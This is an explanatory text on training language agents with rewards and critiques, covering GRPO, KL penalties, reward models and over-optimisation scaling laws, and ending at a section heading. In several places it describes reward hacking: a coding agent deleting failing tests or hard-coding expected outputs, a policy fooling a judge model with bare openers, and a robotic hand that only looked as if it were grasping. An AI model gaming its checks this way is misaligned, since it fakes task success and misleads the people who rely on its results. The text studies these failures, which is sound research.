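# Training language agents with rewards and critiques: how the signals work and how training on them fails

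## Rewards and critiques as training signals

A language agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing what to do next. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further based on how well it performs. This further training uses two kinds of signal, rewards and critiques. Rewards are numbers that grade a piece of behaviour, and critiques are written explanations of what was wrong with it and often how to fix it.

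Rewards came into wide use before critiques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that this model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the success of ChatGPT to this technique. He also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what the designers want, which makes training on it prone to over-optimisation. For tasks where a program can check the answer, newer methods use that program instead of the preference model. Research on feedback in words has also grown quickly, from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred now (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*).

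### A coding agent as a policy

An agent fixing a bug in a software project might read the bug report, open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the failure message, edit again and declare the job done. One complete attempt is called a trajectory, or rollout, and consists of the agent's outputs, its tool calls and everything the environment returned. A turn is one agent output and the reply to it.

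In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish an agent from its harness, the software that runs tool calls, stores memory and retries failed steps. Training on rewards or critiques changes the model inside the harness. This matters when interpreting results because the survey found that the harness often limited the length of task an agent could finish.

The model itself is a policy: a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a whole output $y$ after an input $x$ is a product over tokens:

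$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. Some of the text in a trajectory, such as the contents of a file, comes from the environment. The weights don't influence what the file contains, so the update applies only to tokens the agent wrote.

### From a number to a change in the weights

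Suppose the test suite returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Nobody can differentiate a test suite, so there is no direct way to ask how a small change in the weights would change the result. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the policy's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The left side is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward $R$. A trainer can estimate the right side by sampling. The trainer has the agent make some attempts, works out for each one the change of weights that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by $R-b$, and averages the results. Moving the weights in this direction makes attempts more likely when $R-b$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

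The advantage is $A=R-b$, where $b$ is a baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the attempt itself, and subtracting it does not change the estimate's average. This is because probabilities sum to one, so a constant multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero.

Where should the baseline come from? PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to predict future reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

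$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. The full method also clips the update: once an output has become more or less probable by a set ratio since the trainer sampled it, the incentive to push it further in that direction disappears. *AgentMath* (2025) applies the same formula to whole trajectories of a tool-using agent, with a small constant added to $\sigma$ so that the division never fails.

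Now let the coding agent try the same bug four times. Three sets of rewards show most of what matters about GRPO.

| Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by $\sigma$ as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.0075, −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| four equal rewards | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

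A policy with a single weight shows how the update works. The policy decides only whether the agent reads the failing test before editing, which it does 25% of the time. The weight is the log-odds of reading first, $\ln(0.25/0.75)=-1.10$. In this group of four attempts, only one read the test first, and only that one passed. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.75 for that attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Multiplying the derivatives by the mean-subtracted advantages and averaging gives $(0.75\times0.75+3\times0.25\times0.25)/4=0.19$. With a learning rate of 1 (*DeepSeekMath* used one millionth), the log-odds rise to −0.91, and the agent reads the test first 29% of the time. If the advantages are also divided by $\sigma$, the step is 0.43 and the probability rises to 34%.

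Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a rule for these step sizes when rewards are 0 or 1. The update is a direction, from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, multiplied by $\sigma$ if the trainer divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards, and by $\sigma^2$ if it doesn't. When $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when they all succeed or all fail.

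Unanimous groups are common, and the agent learns nothing from them. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 32% for $p=0.25$ and $G=4$. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. A variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples others.

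The second row of the table shows a more troubling case. Suppose a language model grades patches and gives 0.51 to one attempt and 0.50 to the rest. Without the division, the agent in the one-choice example would go from 25% to 25.04%. With it, the agent again goes to 34%, as if one attempt had passed the tests and three had failed. If the grader's scores vary by 0.01 between readings, that full-sized update is noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each score as the true reward plus an error, so each gap from the group mean is the true gap plus a gap between errors. As the true gap shrinks, the errors dominate. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a bound in which the unavoidable variance of the update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards within the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that for groups of two, the division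 leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

It is less clear how often this does harm. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommenders on rewards averaged over many people's choices. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, $\sigma$ ranges only from 0.33 to 0.50 in groups containing both rewards, so dividing by it is nearly harmless. With averaged rewards, one person's vote out of 40 could receive the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the starting model (explained below) rose from 0.6 to 47. But training with the same reward worked on another model with controls on length, and dividing within each group helped there. The paper treats the amplification of small vote differences as a worst case.

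*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. With the division, a group of eight answers with one success gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops both the division and GRPO's averaging over the length of each output. That averaging reduces the penalty on each token of a long failure, and so favours long failures over short ones. Whether extra weight on hard tasks is a defect depends on the goal of training, though. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

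### Holding the policy in place

Nothing so far stops the policy from moving a long way from where it started. The standard restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer maximises $\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

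The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree. If the reference policy assigns two commands probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained policy assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.19.

Many recent projects leave the penalty out; *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty is there to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, so it is not needed with a rule-based checker, which stays accurate as the policy changes. This argument seems right for a sum with one correct answer, but it is weaker for a coding agent, whose tests cover only some of what the code should do. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that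 a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, reflect weak tests or leaked training data. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, also list limiting drift in the model's language and the forgetting of earlier skills as uses of the penalty, and a correct checker prevents neither problem.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are for a given input:

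$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

Two equally likely commands give an entropy of 0.69, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.50, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Entropy tends to fall as training succeeds, because the agent concentrates on what works. If it falls too early, the agent's attempts become nearly identical, all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small training runs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Its guide to symptoms also lists entropy that collapses and then explodes, so high entropy doesn't prove that training is going well. Entropy can also stay high when an agent varies its wording but ignores the task, a failure that *RAGEN-2* calls template collapse.

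### What a critique adds

An agent that never finds the right file gets the same 0 from the test suite as one that finds it and then makes a mistake on the last line. GRPO gives every token of the failed trajectory the same negative advantage, including the tokens that opened the right file. Over many samples this averages out, because good actions appear more often in successful attempts, but the averaging takes longer as trajectories grow. Chen and colleagues found throughout their survey that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the task gets longer.

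A critique of the same attempt might read, "The new check handles an empty date, but the failing test passes no date at all; return early in both cases." Unlike a numerical reward, the critique identifies the error and includes a fix. But the policy gradient is computed from a number and can't use a sentence directly, so a trainer needs one of three other methods to update the weights from the text.

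Trainers can use critiques in imitation learning. Tayal and colleagues describe training examples made of an input, a critique of a first answer, and a revised answer. The model learns to predict the revised answer token by token, as in pretraining. Early work left out the critique and trained only on the revised answer. Later work kept the critique in the input, so that the model learned how a given criticism leads to a given correction.

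The agent can also use the critique to write a better second patch, which the tests then grade. Reading the critique doesn't change the agent's weights, so without further training it will make the same mistake on the next project. But the agent can be trained on a second attempt that passes, and it may produce one even on tasks where every unaided attempt failed and GRPO would have provided no training signal.

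The remaining method derives token-level targets from the critique. Adding the critique to a model's context changes the probabilities it assigns to each token of the original attempt, and training can move the policy towards these new probabilities. When the policy and the model given the critique are the same model, this is self-distillation.

People often turn the critique into a score and discard the text. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how far they compress feedback, from whole critiques down to a single number for which of two answers is better. A critique compressed to a single number is a reward, and everything in the sections above applies to it. If the text is kept, a model that learns to act on criticism may also act on wrong criticism, and Tayal and colleagues regard the quality of the feedback as the main limit on these methods.

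### Sorting the signals

*Sailing AI by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classifies training signals by source, format and whether they grade an outcome or a step, among other things. For agents, the source of the signal and how much behaviour it grades matter most.

A verifier is a program, such as a test suite, that checks an outcome. A reward model is trained to predict a score, usually using comparisons made by people or other models. A judge model is a language model that reads an output and grades it, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A critique model writes criticism of an output. One language model can act as both judge and critique model, and may give a critique and a grade in the same reply. Any of these may be given privileged information that the agent doesn't have, such as the reference solution.

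| Source | Whole trajectory | One turn | One token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 1 if the file still compiles after this edit | The position of a syntax error |
| Reward model | Predicted preference for the finished patch | Predicted worth of one command | Possible but unusual |
| Judge model | Rubric score for the patch | Grade for one edit | Possible but unusual |
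| Critique model | "The patch hides the error instead of fixing it" | "This edit removed a check that the caller needs" | Probabilities that shift once a model has read the critique |

A grade may cover a whole trajectory or a single turn, but training always changes the weights through the probabilities of individual tokens. A trajectory's grade must therefore be assigned to its tokens, and plain GRPO gives every token the same grade. Grading a single turn can make the update more precise, but it requires a judgment about what counts as progress, which is harder to check than a test result.

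Columns further to the right therefore carry more detail, and rows further down cover more kinds of task, since a judge model can grade the readability of a patch and a test suite cannot. Reliability mostly decreases in the same directions. A developer can look up the fixed ways in which a test suite errs, but the ways a judge model errs are undocumented.

### Four failures

Writers on this kind of training use "collapse", "over-optimisation", "reward hacking" and "regression" loosely, sometimes for the same run. Collapse is a state of the outputs, over-optimisation is a relation between two curves, reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, and regression is a comparison of two versions.

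Collapse is a training failure in which outputs degenerate or stop depending on the input, usually followed by falling task reward. It can happen even when the reward is good and the model isn't exploiting it. Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a checker that compared each final answer with the known one, and varied how they estimated the KL penalty and where they applied it. With $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for each token, one common estimator is $-\log r$ and another is $r-1-\log r$; both average to the true divergence. Training was stable when they subtracted the first from the reward but collapsed when they subtracted the second. The second estimator's extra term, $r-1$, averages to zero, so it doesn't bias the estimate. But when it is part of the reward, it changes the gradient in a way that lowers the probability of outputs the reference model favours,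 so a penalty meant to hold the policy near its starting point partly drives it away.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward (the number that training maximises) keeps rising while the true reward (the quality that the designers want) falls. Verma mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is only one practitioner's run, but it fits the pattern. We can't tell from the pattern whether the policy found one trick or drifted into many slightly worse habits. For learned reward models, the gap between proxy and true reward is regular enough that researchers have fitted scaling laws to it.

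Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The coding agent hacks its reward if it deletes the failing test or writes code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output. Reward hacking can occur in a single trajectory, even when there is no over-optimisation. For example, an agent may hack its reward in 2% of attempts while its other attempts improve enough that the average true reward keeps rising.

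Regression, the simplest of the four, means that a later checkpoint or version does worse than an earlier one on something valued, whatever the cause. *DeepSeekMath* contains a clear case from ordinary text training, with no reward involved. A model with 1.3 billion weights was trained on code and then on mathematics. In the second stage, its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 3.6% to 15.3%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%. Mixing the code and mathematics in one stage gave 29.3% on HumanEval, so the loss came from the order of training and was avoidable.

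A single training run can show both collapse and reward hacking. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained with a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that compared each response with a reference answer. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." This was collapse because the policy used the same few openers for any question, and reward hacking because the judge kept marking them as correct. The usual sign of collapse, a falling reward, was therefore missing, but the shorter responses and the surge in KL divergence revealed the problem.

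## Learned reward models and over-optimisation

The judge in that run had one large flaw, and the policy quickly learned to exploit it. A learned reward model tends to have many smaller flaws, so the policy degrades more slowly and often improves before it gets worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this rise and fall as the recurring pattern in RLHF runs.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

A reward model has to turn many choices, each made by a person between two answers to the same prompt, into a score for each answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer $y_a$ beats answer $y_b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

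$$P(y_a\succ y_b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L=-\sum\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a force of $1-P$. If the preferred answer currently scores 1 lower than its rival, $P$ is 27% and the push is 0.73. If it already scores 3 higher, the push is only 0.05.

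The scores have no natural zero, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. A more serious limit is that the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers. The score for any other answer is an extrapolation from whatever features separated winners from losers in the data. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) name an authoritative tone and formatting as features that often win approval and are easy to learn.

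### Why errors grow under search

An error that barely matters on ordinary answers can dominate once training searches for high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected true reward of

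$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, answers that score 1 have an average true value of 0.5, and answers that score 3 have an average true value of 1.5. The overestimate grows from 0.5 to 1.5 because very high scores are partly due to noise that happened to raise them.

The true reward still rises with the score here, so noise of this kind can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, even when the extra words add nothing.

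One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled many answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. From 10 samples, the winner was "A sponge". From 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with nearly four times the sponge's score. A much larger model, which stood in for the true reward, scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. From 30,000 samples, the winner was a pothole, which the larger model scored 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, and a smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

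### The policy that a KL penalty aims at

The best policy for the penalised objective $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ has an exact form. For an input $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Put this in place of $r$ in the objective, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels:

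$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

The exponential makes rare errors dangerous. Suppose the reference policy writes a particular answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above all the others, which score the same. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes it about 3 times in 100,000. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal policy writes it 18% of the time. A test of the reward model on a few thousand ordinary answers would probably not have included this one.

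### Measuring the rise and fall

To plot true reward during training, researchers would need fresh human judgments at every point on the curve. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's scores.

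They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. The KL divergence it produces is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, the figure the paper uses, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO and, in most runs, no KL penalty. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the base policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

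$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but here $\beta$ already denotes the strength of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as the early gain minus the loss from noise, and $\gamma$ mostly as the damage from answers outside the reward model's training range.

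Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\gamma$. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$, with a height of $\gamma e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$.

As an illustration, take best-of-$n$ with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.25$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to data. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples. With 1,000 samples, about seven times as many, the score is 0.95, a drop that a developer would hardly notice. With 60,000 samples, about 400 times the number at the peak, it is 0.66, so a third of the gain is lost.

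Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to 1,000 samples. It still held when they then ran the experiment up to 60,000, which was an unusually fair test. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$ and so it can't be right near the start of training.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\gamma$, and the change was smooth enough to predict. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods. Their plots of gold score against proxy score looked much more alike.

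The same curve appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train no separate reward model. They fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the link between rewards and probabilities derived above. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these algorithms' results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not eliminate the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

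Results measured against a gold model may not fully carry over to people. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may share errors, in which case using one to judge another would make the second look more accurate than it is. Their design also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

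### How much the preference data allows

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but going through the same data four times did not. Because $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ followed no clean pattern as the data grew, a developer couldn't use the curves to work out how far to optimise against a reward model trained on, say, 50,000 comparisons.

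Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up that question. In their model each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. A policy that has seen $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the base policy can gain no more than

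$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit has the same square-root dependence on KL as Gao and colleagues' curves. The second follows from the number of responses compared. A dataset of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about responses that were not compared. The best of $m$ normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so no method of fitting the proxy can do much better than that. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, and prove the same scaling for noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

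The useful KL budget $K$ therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. With $M=100{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, a value made up for illustration, the data limit the gain to $3.90\sigma$. Doubling the data raises that limit by 4%, to $4.07\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues followed the gold-model design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion weights labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

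However, a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root did. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. The experiments therefore support steeply diminishing returns more firmly than they support the exact formula. They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the results might differ for a project that gathers more comparisons on the same prompts. The experiments did not involve training a policy or collecting human labels.

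The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak. Its guarantee assumes an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy can't lower the true reward on average, so the gain levels off. Fitted reward models don't have this property. The bound limits how high the peak can be, but the drop after it depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

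### Five outputs, two proxies

A proxy's mistakes can matter more than how far training moves the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which two faulty proxies score a policy's five possible outputs.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
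| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Proxy A scores the common outputs almost correctly but scores two rare ones, d and e, far too high. Proxy B gives too high a score to a, the most common output, whose true reward is zero. The base policy's true reward is $0.3\times0.5+0.16\times0.9+0.035\times0.4+0.005\times0.1=0.3085$.

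Under proxy A with $\beta=1/6$, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives multipliers of 1 for a, 15 for b, 122 for c, 250 for d and 403 for e. After rescaling, the good output c rises from 16% to 55%, d reaches 25%, and e reaches only 6% because it started so low. The true reward is 0.666, about the highest it gets. With $\beta=1/20$, the multipliers for d and e are so much larger than the one for c that d reaches 47% and e 33%, and the true reward falls to 0.398. The same formula gives the other rows below.

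| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.300 (A), 0.751 (B) | 0.3085 | 0 |
| Proxy A, $\beta=1/6$ | 0.785 | 0.666 | 1.15 |
| Proxy A, $\beta=1/20$ | 0.923 | 0.398 | 2.66 |
| Proxy B, $\beta=1/6$ | 0.873 | 0.187 | 0.27 |
| Proxy B, $\beta=1/20$ | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.47 |

Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the start. The effect of the first small step depends on the covariance between proxy and true reward across the base policy's outputs, which is $+0.10$ for A and $-0.03$ for B. Proxy B correctly ranks c well above b, d and e, but it misjudges a, which makes up half of the policy's outputs.

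Best-of-$n$ sampling behaves in much the same way. Under proxy A, its true reward reaches about 0.680, then falls towards 0.100 as it converges on e. Wahi designed the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often real reward models resemble B, but it does show that not every imperfect proxy has a safe early phase.

### A proxy made of surface features

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks in the LegalBench benchmark, using a deliberately bad proxy reward. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, compared each count with the model's average before this training, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Because Sahoo and Shenk wrote this formula themselves, the run can't show what errors a reward model learns from comparisons. It does show what happens when GRPO optimises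 a score that rewards only the look of a good answer.

Over about 15,000 scored completions, the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions, wrong on 40% and gave no properly formatted answer on 10%, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7%, wrong on 4% and gave no properly formatted answer on 89%, for an average of +0.03. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero, so the true reward did not show the main effect of training, which was that the model mostly stopped giving properly formatted answers.

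The token limit explains at least some of the missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but completions were capped at 256 tokens and the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that. By the second half of training, the average completion was 250 tokens, so many would have been cut off before the last line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet separate this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer, and a test with a higher limit would help settle this. They used one model and one random seed.

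They also tracked the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over a rolling window of 128 completions. A value near 1 means that completions with higher proxy scores also had higher true rewards, and a value near 0 means that the proxy score gives no information about correctness. At the end of training the correlation was −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 128.

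The correlation between proxy and true reward within each window has weaknesses as a way to detect over-optimisation. It stayed near zero throughout the run, as expected when the proxy ignores correctness, so it showed that the proxy was bad but not when training became harmful. Because the calculation subtracts each window's averages, the correlation can also stay positive in every window while the proxy rises and the true reward falls over thousands of completions. And once nearly all completions have a true reward of 0, there is little variation left to correlate.

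### Remedies

The usual first defence is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have, though they saw signs that this result was sensitive to their training settings. A more basic problem is that a policy's distance from the base doesn't measure the proxy's error. In the five-output example, a KL limit of 1.15 is just large enough to allow the best policy under proxy A. Under proxy B, the same limit allows a policy that always writes the worthless output a, because that policy is only 0.69 from the base.

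Wahi shows that a KL limit caps the growth of the proxy's average overestimate at $W\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where $W$ is the width of the range of the proxy's errors. For proxy B at $\beta=1/20$, the cap is 0.46 and the actual growth is 0.36. The cap gives some protection against a proxy that drifts away from the true reward, but it does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

Early stopping works if a developer can tell when true reward peaks, but the proxy reward doesn't show this. Under proxy A, the proxy reward is 0.785 at the best policy and keeps rising to 0.923. The developer needs a separate measure of true reward, which may be too slow or expensive to train on but practical to run every few dozen steps. In the legal run, 84 held-out questions with known answers would have been enough, because accuracy on them fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The run used a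 KL penalty throughout.

A developer who repeatedly uses the same held-out questions to decide when to stop is slowly optimising against them as well. The true reward also doesn't always rise and then fall. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-$n$ and similar methods in which it can also fall first and recover later, in which case stopping at the first dip would be a mistake.

Averaging several reward models, or combining their scores cautiously, reduces the gain from exploiting the quirks of any one of them. Wahi cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. However, reward models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes, and averaging reduces only the errors they don't share. In the noise model above, with equal variances for the true reward and the error, optimising against a single reward model achieves 50% of the predicted gain. Averaging five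 models with fully independent errors raises this to 83%. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the figure is 63%, and adding more such models could raise it to at most 67%. Continued training against the same ensemble then favours whatever all its members overrate.

Refreshing the preference data addresses the cause of over-optimisation. Developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that it has been trained on outputs like those it will score, and then continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\gamma d\log k$ to the gold score. They did not test this formula, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough. The slow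 returns to data in Aouad and colleagues' bound may not apply here, because the bound assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and comparisons aimed at the policy's latest outputs could be more informative.

New labels correct only the mistakes that labellers can see. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from people who found this convincing would have raised the reward for it again.

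## Rewards for single steps

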